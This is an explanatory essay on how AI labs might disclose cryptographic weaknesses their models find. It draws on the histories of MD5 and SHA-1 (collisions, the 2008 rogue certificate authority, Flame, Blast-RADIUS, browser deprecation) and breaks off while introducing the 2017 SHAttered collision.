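# How AI labs should handle dangerous discoveries: lessons from replacing MD5 and SHA-1

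## Background: cryptographic weaknesses, replacement and disclosure

AI models can now find attacks on software and cryptography that people everywhere depend on. A company whose model finds such an attack must decide whom to tell, how much to reveal and when.

Disclosure decisions are harder in cryptography than in ordinary software. The maker of a faulty program can repair it, but when an algorithm has a serious mathematical flaw, everyone who uses it has to switch to another, which has usually taken years. The replacement of MD5 and SHA-1, two algorithms from the 1990s, has a long public record because researchers published attacks on both while much of the internet still relied on them.

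### What cryptography protects

When a customer opens a bank's website, the browser must make sure that the site belongs to the bank and that nobody else can read the password sent over the network.

A valid digital signature shows who sent a message and that nobody has altered it since. The bank's server holds a private key, which is a secret number, and hands out a matching public key. Only someone with the private key can produce a valid signature on a message, but anyone with the public key can check it.

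The browser still needs to know that the public key is the bank's and not an impostor's. It relies on a certificate, a signed file that ties a website's name to its public key. A certificate authority, an organization that browser makers trust to check that the name and key belong together, signs and issues the file.

The authority's software runs the file through a hash function, which turns any file into a short fixed-length fingerprint, and then signs the fingerprint rather than the whole file. This is safe only while nobody can make a collision, meaning two different files with the same fingerprint. An attacker who can make one could ask the authority to sign a harmless file and then attach the signature to a harmful file with the same fingerprint, which would pass the same check.

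Hash functions are also used for authenticating messages, deriving keys and generating random numbers (Barker, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility*). An attack that breaks a hash function for one use does not necessarily break it for the others. MD5 no longer resists collisions, but Aumasson (2020), in *Too Much Crypto*, expects that nobody will ever find a file that matches a fingerprint fixed in advance, which is harder than finding a collision.

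Once the browser has checked the bank's identity, the two computers agree on a shared secret key, a step cryptographers call key establishment. They then use that key to encrypt everything they send, usually with a cipher named AES. Anyone who copies the traffic sees only scrambled data.

Some of these parts are more exposed to new mathematics than others. The cryptographer Matthew Green (2026), in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results*, writes that the designers of ciphers like AES deliberately make them messy and hard to untangle. Signatures and key establishment depend on public-key algorithms, which need a neat mathematical problem that is easy in one direction, hard in the other, and has a hidden shortcut for the holder of the private key. People have found only a handful of such problems. Green thinks too few researchers have worked on them for anyone to be certain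 that no good attacks remain to be found, which leaves a lot of room for AI to make progress.

### Why an algorithm is harder to fix than a program

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two kinds of flaw found by the company's model Claude Mythos Preview. The first kind was in cryptographic libraries, the shared code that programmers use instead of writing their own encryption. The algorithms in those libraries were sound, but the libraries' developers had made mistakes in implementing them. A library's maintainers can fix such mistakes with a patch. A patched copy uses the same algorithm, so it can still exchange data with unpatched copies, and each user can update without waiting for anyone else.

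The model also found flaws in the mathematics of algorithms. Patching a program can't fix these flaws, because even a perfect implementation of the algorithm would have them. The only remedy is migration, which means replacing the algorithm in every system that uses it. Both ends of a connection have to change, because a browser that drops the old algorithm can no longer connect to a server that supports nothing else.

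The number of people involved grows quickly. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024) describes the changes needed for the current move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. Standards bodies must revise the protocols computers use to communicate. Library maintainers must add the new algorithms, and hardware makers must upgrade or redesign the chips that store keys. Certificate authorities need new systems for issuing certificates. Application developers often cannot change their own products until all of this is done, and their customers must then buy and install the new versions.

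No single organization controls the whole process of replacing a cryptographic algorithm. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that standardizes cryptography, sets rules for federal agencies. The Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards organization, revises internet protocols. Neither can switch off an algorithm on a hospital's server or a satellite. Barker and colleagues describe server operators who hesitate to disable a bad algorithm for fear that some visitors will be unable to connect. Certificates cause a particular problem because an authority's own certificate may have to last for decades, and a browser that rejects its signature algorithm also rejects every certificate signed with it. Sometimes one person pushes for the change, as with RC4, a weak cipher that web browsers supported until an engineer named Andrei Popov led a campaign against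 it.

Cryptographic standards are slow to replace. NIST standardized AES in 2001 to succeed an older cipher, Triple DES, which it disallowed only in 2024, 23 years later. A common standard for secure email added support for AES in 2004 and made it compulsory in 2010. Moody and colleagues estimate that a new standard usually takes 10 to 20 years to reach full use.

These figures show how long organizations take when the change is not urgent. Triple DES weakened gradually, and Barker and colleagues note that algorithms rarely fail without warning. In an emergency, an administrator can disable an algorithm with a configuration setting and accept losing the connections that depend on it. But if a device's maker fixed the algorithm at the factory, the owner has to replace the device. Barker and colleagues recommend building for cryptographic agility, the ability to replace an algorithm quickly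 without rebuilding the system.

NIST retires algorithms in steps. Organizations may still use a "deprecated" algorithm at some risk, but they may not use a "disallowed" one for the specified purpose. "Legacy use" means that they may read or check old data with the algorithm but not protect new data. In their 2024 draft, Moody and colleagues took 2035 as the main target for finishing the post-quantum migration in US federal systems. But Johnson (2026), in *NIST mulls more ‘aggressive’ timeline on PQC migration*, reported in December that the agency was considering faster deprecation.

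### From a weakness on paper to a working attack

Some published attacks take too much computation to endanger anyone. Cryptographers measure an algorithm's strength by the work needed to break it. NIST defines an algorithm as having S bits of security if breaking it takes roughly 2^S basic operations. Each extra bit doubles the work, so an attack that needs 2^80 steps takes 2^20 (about a million) times as much work as one that needs 2^60.

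The table converts some of these numbers into time, assuming that one processor core performs a billion steps a second. Real attacks are often slower because a single step can involve a lot of computation.

| Steps needed | One core | 10,000 cores |
|---|---|---|
| 2^40 | 18 minutes | a tenth of a second |
| 2^60 | 37 years | 32 hours |
| 2^80 | 38 million years | 3,800 years |
| 2^128 | about 10^22 years | about 10^18 years |

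A company or university with a large cluster can carry out an attack of 2^60 steps. Whether an attack of 2^80 steps is feasible depends on the attacker. Aumasson calculated in 2020 that the world's Bitcoin miners performed about 2^74 hash computations every ten minutes, a rate at which 2^80 would take about eleven hours. Mining machines can do only one kind of computation, but their speed shows that 80-bit security is no longer a safe margin. Most applications now aim for 128 bits, at which brute force is infeasible. Aumasson quotes John Kelsey of NIST, who compared the difference between 80 and 128 bits to the difference between a mission to Mars and one to Alpha Centauri.

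To resist collisions, a hash function needs an output about twice as long as its intended security level in bits. SHA-1 produces 160-bit fingerprints, so its designers expected only 80 bits of security against collisions. An attacker looking for a collision can use any two files that match, and can therefore compare each new file with all the earlier ones. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of files, so about 2^80 files are enough to make a match likely.

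Researchers call any method an attack if it beats the generic one, even if nobody could ever run it. Aumasson's example is a method that takes 2^230 steps where the designers promised 2^256, which breaks the algorithm in theory but threatens no one. One of Anthropic's results from July 2026 is an attack of this kind on a weakened AES with 7 of the usual 10 rounds of scrambling. According to Green, it needs 2^89 operations after the victim has encrypted 2^105 messages chosen by the attacker. The number of messages alone makes the attack impractical, so whether an attack is a practical threat depends on the data and memory it requires as well as the number of steps.

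The other main result was closer to practice and concerned HAWK, a proposed signature algorithm not yet in use. The best attack on the smallest version of HAWK had been thought to take 2^64 steps. Claude Mythos Preview reduced that to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions still could not be attacked in practice.

Practical attacks are also much easier to confirm. Green observes that anyone can run the HAWK code and see whether it recovers a key. Two Anthropic researchers spent nearly a month convincing themselves that the AES attack, which nobody can run, was correct.

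### Forged signatures and recorded secrets

The damage a practical attack does over time depends on what the algorithm was protecting. A login or a certificate check happens at one moment, and according to Moody and colleagues, authentication stays secure as long as the algorithm and keys are sound at that moment. If someone learns to forge signatures next year, the forgeries will work only against systems that still accept the algorithm, and owners can protect their systems from new forgeries by no longer accepting it.

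Some devices are exceptions because they check the signature on their software updates with code that nobody can change after manufacture, so a forger can attack them for as long as they run. Old records are another difficulty. The Space Review gives the example of satellite logs signed today that may be needed as evidence in a dispute in 2037. If the signature algorithm is broken by then, a forger could produce a false log that looks just as authentic. Switching off an algorithm also does not undo a forgery that has already worked, such as one that installed malicious software.

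An adversary can record encrypted traffic today, store it, and read it once an attack exists. Security specialists call this "harvest now, decrypt later". NIST describes it as a threat from future quantum computers, but a mathematical attack on the algorithm that set up the keys would work just as well. Migrating to a new algorithm protects only data sent afterwards. Modern protocols use a fresh key for each session, which stops someone who steals the server's long-term key from reading earlier sessions. But an attacker who can break key establishment can work out each session's key from the recording.

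Moody and colleagues explain the urgency with Mosca's theorem. X is the number of years data must stay secret, Y is the number of years migration will take, and Z is the number of years until an attack becomes available. Data encrypted with the old algorithm on the last day of migration must stay secret until X + Y years from now. If X + Y is greater than Z, attackers will be able to decrypt some of the data while it must still be secret. A hospital that must keep records private for 25 years and needs ten years to migrate is already late if the attack is less than 35 years away.

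The rule was meant for quantum computers, where Z is a guess at how long it will take to build one that can break current cryptography. When an AI company already has an attack, Z becomes the time until someone hostile has it too. The company can shorten Z by publishing details that help others find the attack. It can also shorten Y, the time needed to migrate, by warning the people who have to replace the algorithm.

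### Five options for the finder

A company in this position can choose among five courses, and it can combine some of them.

- Full publication gives everyone the method, attackers included. Outsiders can check the result and look for similar flaws elsewhere. *Formally Modeling the Terrapin Attack on SSH* (2026), a study of a known attack on a protocol for logging in to remote computers, defends publication on the ground that silence would hurt defenders more than attackers. Its argument rests on the fact that attackers already had the method, which is not true of an attack that only one company knows.

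- Coordinated disclosure means telling those who can fix a flaw first, and the public after a fix or a deadline. In the meantime those who know observe an embargo, an agreed period of silence. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about its attack in June 2026 and published in late July. That was a simple case, with a small group to inform and no users to protect. For an algorithm in wide use, the people who have to act number in the thousands, and a secret shared with thousands is unlikely to hold.

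- A company can also issue a warning without the method, as Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI did on 5 December for weaknesses that their unreleased models had found in cryptography now in use. Defenders learn that they should hurry. They have to take the claim on trust, however, and rivals learn that there is something to find.

- Staged release lets a finding, or the model that made it, out in steps to wider groups. Before it published its July results, Anthropic gave advance copies to the US government and to partners in industry. Each step gives more defenders a head start and adds more people who might leak.

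- Secrecy keeps the method from attackers for as long as nobody else finds it. It also leaves defenders with no reason to migrate, while the store of recorded traffic grows. The danger is rediscovery, in which someone else finds the same flaw independently. Green's account of the HAWK attack suggests that this danger is real for AI findings: the attack needed no new mathematics, only a more thorough use of tools that were already well known.

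## MD5: from the first warnings to forged certificates

*The MD5 Message-Digest Algorithm* (Rivest, 1992) introduced a hash function meant for digital signatures. Rivest, a cryptographer at MIT, conjectured that nobody could feasibly produce a collision, meaning two files with the same MD5 fingerprint. In 2008, researchers used a collision to set up a certificate authority that every major browser trusted. Cryptographers had been advising against MD5 in signatures since 1996 and had produced the first collisions in 2004.

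### Early warnings, 1993 to 1996

MD5 splits a file into 64-byte blocks. It starts from a fixed 128-bit value and mixes in the blocks one at a time, and the final value is the fingerprint. Cryptographers call the mixing step the compression function. The early attacks worked on this step but not on MD5 as a whole.

At a conference in 1993, den Boer and Bosselaers showed that two different starting values could lead to the same MD5 output (*Collisions for the compression function of MD5*, 1994). A forger could not use this result, because the standard fixes the starting value. But it meant that nobody could now apply to MD5 the theorem that derives the security of a hash function built like MD5 from the security of its compression function.

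Hans Dobbertin of the German Information Security Agency got much closer to a full MD5 collision in 1996. *The Status of MD5 After a Recent Attack* (Dobbertin, 1996) reported two different blocks that gave the same output from the same starting value, found in about ten hours on an ordinary PC. The starting value was still not the one in the standard. Dobbertin expected that closing this gap would take hard work but could be done.

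MD5 was then the most widely implemented hash function. Dobbertin judged that the attack did not yet threaten practical uses but came "rather close", and advised against building MD5 into future signature schemes. As alternatives, he recommended SHA-1, which NIST had proposed in 1995, and RIPEMD-160, which Dobbertin, Bosselaers and Preneel (1996) had designed that spring in response to the new attacks. Some readers drew the same conclusion at once. In *Collisions in the MD5 compression function*, an online explanation of the result, Visser argued that newer versions of the encryption program PGP should replace MD5.

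Dobbertin's advice applied to new designs and set no date for removing MD5 from existing ones. It also left MD5 in place for uses that do not depend on collision resistance. Both limits were reasonable given the evidence, but they let an organization that already signed with MD5 keep doing so without contradicting the advice.

### Real collisions, 2004 to 2007

Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues presented the first collisions for full MD5 in August 2004 and published their method the following year. By the end of 2008, an ordinary PC could produce such a collision in less than a second.

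These collisions were hard to abuse because the two files had to be identical except for a short stretch of random-looking bytes, which the attacker could not choose. Forging a bank's certificate, for example, requires two files with different names in them.

Researchers removed the restriction in stages. In 2005 Arjen Lenstra, Benne de Weger and Wang made two certificates with different public keys that could carry the same signature. Both certificates named the same owner, so a forger still could not use one to pose as somebody else.

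In 2007 Marc Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger published a chosen-prefix collision, in which the attacker freely chooses how each file begins. The two certificates could now name different owners. But an authority adds details of its own to each certificate, such as a serial number and the time of issue, and the attacker still had to know these before starting the computation. Researchers thought this would be hard to arrange with a real authority.

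Many authorities had already given up MD5 voluntarily, but others had not, according to Fillinger and Stevens in *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware*.

### The rogue certificate authority of 2008

In July 2008, Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger began working with a group that included the security researchers Alexander Sotirov, Jacob Appelbaum and David Molnar to find out whether the attack would work on a real certificate authority. *MD5 considered harmful today* (Sotirov, Stevens and colleagues, 2008) describes what they did.

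The team collected about 30,000 website certificates from authorities that Firefox trusted. About 9,000 of them, or 30%, had MD5 signatures. Six authorities had issued MD5 certificates that year, but 97% of the MD5 certificates in the sample came from RapidSSL, a low-cost brand belonging to the American company VeriSign. One of the other five operated under the name RSA Data Security, the company whose newsletter had carried Dobbertin's warning in 1996. The Register's *Weak sigs found on one in seven SSL sites* (2009) reports a larger survey by the internet monitoring firm Netcraft, which counted 135,000 valid MD5 certificates in December 2008, about 14% of the total. RapidSSL had signed 128,000 of them.

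RapidSSL was also the easiest target, because it issued certificates automatically and the details it added were predictable. The attack needed that predictability as well as MD5. TC TrustCenter, another of the six, said it was not vulnerable because it used random serial numbers and no longer processed requests automatically. The team called random serial numbers a stopgap and urged certificate authorities to abandon MD5.

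The researchers used more than 200 PlayStation 3 game consoles at EPFL, a university in Lausanne, for the computation. Each attempt took about 18 hours on the consoles, followed by 3 to 10 hours on a PC. The whole job took a little over 2^51 steps. Fillinger and Stevens estimate that finding such a collision by brute force would take about 2^65 steps, roughly ten thousand times as many.

Three weekends of attempts failed because of timing. On the fourth weekend, in early November 2008, RapidSSL signed a harmless-looking website certificate that the team had prepared. The signature was also valid for a second certificate that RapidSSL had never seen, which made its holder a certificate authority. The team had spent $657 on certificates. In the slides for their talk, Sotirov and colleagues estimated that renting the computing power would have cost about $20,000, or $2,000 with further improvements.

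The holder of this second certificate could issue a certificate for any website. An attacker who also diverted a victim's connection could show a perfect copy of a bank's site, with the usual padlock in the browser. The bank could not protect itself by using a better hash function, because browsers accepted certificates from any authority they trusted. Websites that already had ordinary MD5 certificates were in no more danger than others, because the attack worked only on a certificate that the attacker had prepared before the authority signed it. The authorities could therefore prevent new forgeries by no longer signing with MD5.

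The cryptographer Bruce Schneier agreed that the authorities should have moved to a better algorithm years earlier, but he thought the forgery mattered little in practice. Firewall.cx's *Researchers hack VeriSign's SSL scheme for securing Web sites* quotes his reason, that people never check certificates anyway. This is a fair point about careless users, whom a fraudster can fool without any cryptography. It applies less to automatic software updates, where a program checks the signature and no user is involved.

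### Who knew before the talk

The team presented its results at a hacker conference in Berlin on 30 December 2008. It had told Microsoft and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, in advance, but only after both signed confidentiality agreements. Microsoft then acted as go-between with the certificate authorities. In a message to a security mailing list the day after the presentation, Sotirov (2008) credited the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, with negotiating the agreements.

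The researchers avoided contacting VeriSign directly because they feared it would go to court to stop the talk. In *Versign's Bad Response to the MD5-SSL Crisis* (2009), Errata Security thought the fear was justified. The author had worked with a researcher whom the network equipment maker Cisco threatened over a talk, and recalled FBI agents visiting Errata Security's offices during another dispute. In *Companies, Courts, and Computer Security* (2008), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin warned that the public might never have learned of the attack. He argued that if legal threats scare honest researchers away from studying systems in use, only criminals will look for the flaws.

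VeriSign's vice president Tim Callan complained that journalists had received briefings but the company that had to respond had not. He acknowledged a warning from Microsoft but said that the confidentiality agreement had kept any meaningful detail out of it. Sotirov disputed this in a reply reprinted by Liquidmatrix, a security news site, writing that the team had contacted VeriSign before the talk, strongly advised it to drop MD5 and reviewed its plans for doing so. Errata Security quotes from the notice, which named RapidSSL and FreeSSL as vulnerable and stated that the team had already obtained colliding certificates from real authorities.

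This evidence suggests that VeriSign knew which service was at risk and what to change, but not how the attack worked. It did not need those details, because browsers already supported SHA-1 and VeriSign could fix the problem by signing with that instead. VeriSign switched RapidSSL to SHA-1 four hours after the demonstration, according to IT World Canada's *Rogue SSL certificate exploit puts VeriSign on the spot*.

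The team published its two matching certificates so that anyone could confirm the collision by computing their fingerprints. To limit the danger, it kept the rogue authority's private key secret and dated its certificate to August 2004, so that browsers would reject it as expired. The team also withheld its improvements to the 2007 method and the software that implemented them. The researchers estimated that a skilled team with experience in the field would need at least a month to repeat the work.

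This gave the authorities time to act. Errata Security argued that VeriSign needed no earlier notice, because it could fix the problem in a day while attackers needed a month. The argument holds only where one company can end the danger by changing a setting, as with RapidSSL.

The researchers released their paper on 11 March 2009, 71 days after the talk, and their software on 16 June, 168 days after the talk. They explained that by June the main certificate authorities had not used MD5 for almost half a year.

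Old certificates took longer to disappear. In February 2009, Chromium's *MD5 Certificate Statistics* reported that some browser makers planned to stop accepting MD5 certificates, but that the date depended partly on how many sites still used them. In August 2012, Netcraft's *Governments and banks still using weak MD5-signed SSL certificates* counted 1,300 websites with such certificates, including several government sites. That was about 1% of the number of certificates Netcraft had found in 2008.

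### Flame, 2012

In response to the demonstration, Microsoft barred the certificate authorities that Windows trusted from using MD5 signatures, starting on 15 January 2009, only 16 days after the talk. But it overlooked one of its own services, which still used MD5 to sign the licensing certificates it issued to customers, and attackers found that service.

In May 2012, security companies and Iran's computer emergency team announced the discovery of Flame, a spying program that had infected computers in the Middle East, most of them in Iran. It recorded keystrokes, screens, Skype conversations and sound from microphones. Fillinger and Stevens cite a Washington Post report in which unnamed officials attributed Flame to the United States and Israel.

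Flame could spread by posing as a Windows security update. Its makers had attacked the licensing service in essentially the same way the researchers had attacked RapidSSL, and obtained a certificate that let them sign software as Microsoft. This time the check was automatic, and Windows computers accepted the false update because its signature was valid.

Stevens examined the forged certificate with a tool that detects traces of collision attacks. CWI, the Dutch research institute where he worked, published the analysis in June 2012. The attackers had apparently carried out the collision in February 2010, about 15 months after the researchers obtained their rogue certificate. The attackers used a variant of the attack unknown in public research, not the software that the team released in June 2009. Stevens concluded that they might have begun developing their variant before that release.

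Fillinger and Stevens later reconstructed much of the attack. They estimated that each collision took about 2^49.3 steps, or 40,000 hours on a single processor core. About 560 cores, a number within reach of a university research group, could do that in three days. The best published method needed only about 2^44.6 steps, roughly 27 times fewer. The makers of Flame clearly had expert cryptanalysts, but Fillinger and Stevens found no sign that the attack's techniques were better than the public ones.

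Flame complicates the case for withholding the software in 2008. Withholding it for six months probably did little to stop attackers who could develop their own method, but releasing it did create a danger. The researchers thought MD5 signatures were no longer allowed. The licensing service still issued them, and CWI acknowledges that any knowledgeable attacker could have exploited this from June 2009.

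The 27 months between the collision and Flame's discovery also show that a lack of known attacks proves little. In January 2009, the certificate authority Comodo (2009) told customers that there had been no documented attacks using the MD5 flaw. The researchers had been more careful in their talk, saying there was no way to tell whether someone had already carried out their attack, because the certificate that the authority sees looks harmless.

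### Blast-RADIUS, 2024

Long after certificate authorities had abandoned MD5, researchers found another practical attack on it, this time in RADIUS. This protocol from 1991 lets a device such as a router pass a login request to a central server, which accepts or refuses it. Companies and internet providers use it for Wi-Fi, remote access to private networks, industrial control systems and network equipment.

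Goldberg, Haller and colleagues (2024) showed in *RADIUS/UDP Considered Harmful* that an attacker positioned between the device and the server could forge the server's answer and make the device accept a login with false credentials. The team, which included Stevens, named the attack Blast-RADIUS. According to Cloudflare's *RADIUS/UDP vulnerable to improved MD5 collision attack*, an attacker could use it to become the administrator of a network device and control the traffic passing through it.

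The flaw was in the protocol itself, because RADIUS relies on MD5 to show that an answer is genuine. An administrator can't simply switch to another hash function the way VeriSign had. An optional check on each message blocks the forgery, and the CERT Coordination Center, which helps researchers and manufacturers handle flaws, warned that systems that did not require this check were exposed. Coopersmith (2024) forwarded the notice to a security mailing list in *CVE-2024-3596*.

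The team first made the attack work in January 2024. According to CWI's *Vulnerability demonstrated in RADIUS/UDP network protocol*, the researchers then kept it private while they worked with manufacturers on fixes. CERT coordinated the disclosure, and the public learned of the flaw on 9 July, almost 20 years after Wang and colleagues presented their collisions.

Goldberg and colleagues hope the attack will persuade manufacturers and the Internet Engineering Task Force to retire this form of RADIUS and require an encrypted connection. This change will take time. Tenable's *CVE-2024-3596* (2024), an entry in a database of known flaws, lists separate advisories from several manufacturers and a draft standard on retiring the old protocol. The entry was still changing in October 2026, 27 months after publication.

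### Did it take a demonstration to move people?

| Date | Step | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| April 1992 | Rivest publishes MD5 | – |
| 1993 | Den Boer and Bosselaers find a flaw in the compression function | 1 year |
| May 1996 | Dobbertin finds collisions in the compression function | 3 years |
| August 2004 | Wang and colleagues present collisions for the whole of MD5 | 8 years 3 months |
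| 2005 | Researchers make two certificates that can share a signature | Under 1 year |
| May 2007 | Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger publish chosen-prefix collisions | About 2 years |
| November 2008 | Sotirov and colleagues obtain a rogue certificate authority | 1 year 6 months |
| February 2010 | Flame's makers forge a Microsoft certificate | 1 year 3 months |
| January 2024 | Goldberg and colleagues break RADIUS logins | 13 years 11 months |

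A certificate authority that started to replace MD5 after Dobbertin's warning had twelve and a half years before the 2008 forgery. One that waited for real collisions had four years and three months, and one that waited for chosen-prefix collisions had eighteen months. Bellovin estimated that the change would take a year to plan and another to carry out. By that estimate, an authority that started in 2004 would have finished before the forgery, but one that started in 2007 would not.

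VeriSign's behavior supports the common view that only a demonstration persuades people to act. It had heard the general advice for years and had received a specific warning through Microsoft, but it changed RapidSSL only after the talk. The researchers drew this lesson with a qualification, writing in their slides that making a theoretical attack real is "sometimes the only way" to bring about change.

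VeriSign claimed it had already planned to finish phasing out MD5 by the end of January 2009. If so, the demonstration brought the change forward by only a month. But Sotirov's team had seen VeriSign's plans before the talk, so the company may have set that date in response to the team's warning.

Most of the industry had moved from MD5 to a safer algorithm before anyone had forged a certificate. Excluding RapidSSL's certificates, only about 1% of those in the researchers' sample and in Netcraft's survey used MD5. Comodo, which described itself as the second-largest issuer of high-assurance certificates, announced in January 2009 that none of its certificates used MD5. Companies may have chosen SHA-1 for reasons other than MD5's weaknesses, and Comodo had a commercial interest in advertising its choice.

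Binding rules also protected some certificates from the 2008 attack. Extended-validation certificates, for which an authority checks the owner's identity more thoroughly, were safe because their rules did not allow MD5.

Almost every issuer had therefore followed the advice against MD5, but one large issuer had not. Browsers trusted it as much as any other, so its certificates put every website at risk. It took the demonstration to persuade that company, and the demonstration also led Microsoft to make the advice a rule for every authority that Windows trusted.

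Despite advice and demonstrations, MD5 stayed in use in places where people had forgotten it or never looked. Microsoft had accepted that MD5 was unsafe and was working to replace it, but overlooked its own licensing service. Fifteen years after the Berlin talk, the RADIUS protocol still used MD5, and few researchers had studied the protocol's security. In both cases, a search for every remaining use of MD5 would have helped more than further proof that it was weak.

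## SHA-1: how long a planned replacement took

Most certificate authorities that gave up MD5 moved to SHA-1. When researchers announced the first attack on SHA-1 in 2005, NIST had already approved a replacement, SHA-2, a family of stronger hash functions designed by the US National Security Agency. The attack was far too expensive for anyone to carry out at the time, so websites and governments had years of warning. Browsers still accepted SHA-1 certificates for twelve years after the announcement, and NIST does not plan to retire SHA-1 completely until the end of 2030.

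### The first attack, 2005

In February 2005, FCW's *Hashing out encryption* quoted William Burr of NIST as saying that SHA-1 "is not broken" and that there was little reason to expect it would be soon. The same month, Schneier's *SHA-1 Broken* reported that Xiaoyun Wang and two colleagues had found an attack on the full function. Wang had presented the MD5 collisions the year before.

Wang, Yin and Yu (2005) showed how to find a collision in fewer than 2^69 steps, about 2,000 times fewer than the 2^80 that brute force needs. Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues (2017), in *The first collision for full SHA-1*, measured one processor core at about 10 million SHA-1 computations a second. At that speed, 2^69 steps would take 1.8 million years.

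Even so, Schneier thought the result made SHA-1 unfit for digital signatures. The result did not affect uses where collisions don't matter, such as HMAC, which authenticates messages with a shared key.

Wang soon improved the attack. In April, NIST (2006) estimated that it would take about 2^63 steps, which a well-funded attacker could manage. Nobody had yet produced a collision to confirm this, but NIST accepted the result. It told federal agencies to move their signatures to SHA-2 quickly and to stop relying on new SHA-1 signatures by the end of 2010.

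The attack made NIST's advice more urgent but did not change its deadline. In 2004, NIST had already planned to phase out SHA-1 in 2010, and Burr's reason was that computers were getting faster. NIST said the main obstacle to moving sooner was that most systems then in use could not check SHA-2 signatures, and many might not be able to for several more years.

### NIST extends its deadline

When 2010 ended, NIST gave agencies more time, letting them keep signing with SHA-1 at their own risk until the end of 2013 (Barker and Roginsky, 2011, *Transitions*).

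NIST's stated reasons for extending the use of SHA-1 had little to do with SHA-1 itself. NIST had grouped it with other algorithms that offered about 80 bits of security, including signatures made with 1,024-bit keys. Researchers had made slower progress against those keys than NIST expected, and some common protocols still required them, so NIST allowed them for three more years and gave SHA-1 the same extension. Barker and Roginsky acknowledged the attacks on SHA-1 but counted it as an 80-bit algorithm "for the purpose of discussion". However, they advised agencies to avoid it for signing certificates, a use they considered very high risk.

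Agencies, including NIST, missed the new deadline too. Netcraft's *NIST continues using SHA-1 algorithm after banning it* (2014) reported that NIST's website received a new SHA-1 certificate on 23 January 2014, three weeks after the ban took effect. NIST replaced the certificate after the article appeared. The US Navy, several bankruptcy courts and the federal health insurance site had also obtained new SHA-1 certificates.

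Few organizations outside the government had moved either. The CA/Browser Forum, in which certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, had discouraged SHA-1 since 2011. In February 2014, nine years after the first attack, Netcraft found SHA-1 signatures on more than 98% of the certificates in use on the web and on more than 92% of those issued that year.

### Browser makers set dates, 2013 to 2017

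The change came from the companies that decide which certificates a computer accepts. In November 2013, Microsoft (2013) announced that the certificate authorities Windows trusted could not issue SHA-1 certificates for websites or software after 1 January 2016. Microsoft's *Security Advisory 2880823* (2013) said the company would stop recognizing existing SHA-1 certificates after 2016.

Netcraft expected these dates to force the authorities to adopt SHA-2. It thought three years was generous, since most website owners would have to renew their certificates within that time anyway. But it counted 256,000 SHA-1 certificates that were valid beyond the start of 2017, and their owners would have to replace them early.

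Google made the deadline visible to users about two years before it arrived. Chromium Blog's *Gradually Sunsetting SHA-1* (September 2014) announced that Chrome would start marking websites as less than fully trustworthy that November if their SHA-1 certificates were valid past the cutoff of 1 January 2017. Site owners could regain the browser's full approval by switching to SHA-2. Google later adjusted the schedule but kept the final date, according to VentureBeat's *Google will drop SHA-1 encryption from Chrome by January 1, 2017*.

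The CA Security Council, a group of leading certificate authorities, complained that Google was moving too fast. The council relied on a 2012 forecast by the cryptographer Jesse Walker that a collision would cost $700,000 in 2015 and $173,000 in 2018. Schneier had concluded that organized criminals could afford one by 2018, and the council took this to mean that no attack would be practical before then. *Why Google is Hurrying the Web to Kill SHA-1* (2014) called the council's position "absolutely cartoonish". The forecast was at best a guide to what criminals could afford, and a government could easily have paid $700,000 in 2015.

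New research soon undercut the authorities' reading of the forecast. In October 2015, Stevens and two other researchers found a collision in SHA-1's compression function, the same part of the algorithm that Dobbertin had attacked in MD5. The computation took ten days on 64 graphics cards. From this they estimated that a collision for the whole of SHA-1 would cost between $75,000 and $120,000. The CA/Browser Forum was then considering a proposal to allow new SHA-1 certificates throughout 2016. According to Stevens and colleagues, the estimate led to the proposal being withdrawn almost at once.

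VeriSign had stopped signing with MD5 only after researchers forged a certificate. With SHA-1, a credible estimate of what an attack would cost was enough to defeat a request to extend the deadline. The experience with MD5 may have helped. Having a deadline already in place also helped, because opponents of the extension only had to keep a rule that everyone had already planned for.

The ban on new SHA-1 certificates took effect on 1 January 2016. By November, only 2.5% of the certificates found online used SHA-1, according to *SHA-1 Deprecation 2017*, a guide from the certificate authority AffirmTrust. Netcraft's 98% comes from a different count, but the drop is far too large for a difference in method to explain.

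Chrome began treating all websites with SHA-1 certificates as insecure in January 2017. Firefox followed on 24 February, and Microsoft (2017) blocked them in Edge and Internet Explorer 11 on 9 May.

The web took about three and a half years to replace SHA-1 after Microsoft set its dates. Fixed dates and warnings helped, as did the small number of companies involved. Public websites need certificates that the main browsers accept, so a few browser makers could decide for millions of site owners. Most of those owners only had to install a new certificate.

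Even if someone had set the dates in 2005, the web might not have been able to finish in 2008, because support for SHA-2 was still spreading. Windows XP, for example, gained it only with an update in 2008. Some of the nine years before 2014 went into preparing for the change, even though the count of certificates barely changed.

### Devices that could not follow

A browser can gain support for a new hash function through an update, but many old phones no longer received updates, and the makers of embedded devices, such as the computers inside industrial equipment, often never planned for any. A website that moved to SHA-2 lost the visitors whose devices could not check its new certificate.

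Card payments were harder to move to SHA-2. If a payment firm's server presents a SHA-2 certificate to a terminal that supports only SHA-1, the terminal refuses the connection and the shop cannot take cards. Replacing the terminals means visiting or contacting every shop that has one. In 2016, browser makers agreed to let certificate authorities issue new SHA-1 certificates to a few payment firms after the ban.

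Other systems avoided the ban because the CA/Browser Forum's rules covered only authorities' certificates that browsers still trusted. An authority could withdraw one of its certificates from the browsers' lists and keep using it to issue SHA-1 certificates for older equipment. Stevens and colleagues found that Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, was still selling SHA-1 certificates in 2017. They also reported that up to 10% of card payment systems used certificates outside the Forum's rules.

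They were right to regret these gaps, since SHA-1 was no safer in a payment terminal than in a browser. But withdrawing an authority's certificate meant that up-to-date browsers no longer trusted it, so a certificate forged under it could deceive only the older devices that still did. Delaying the ban for everyone would have left all browsers exposed for the sake of those devices.

### SHAttered, February 2017

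On 23 February 2017, a team from CWI and Google published two PDF files with different contents but the same SHA-1 fingerprint. Their attack, which they named SHAttered, produced the first public collision for the full function, twelve years after Wang's attack.

The SHAttered website, *We have broken SHA-1 in practice* (2017), gives the example of a fraudster who gets a tenant to sign one rental agreement, then attaches the signature to another with a higher rent.

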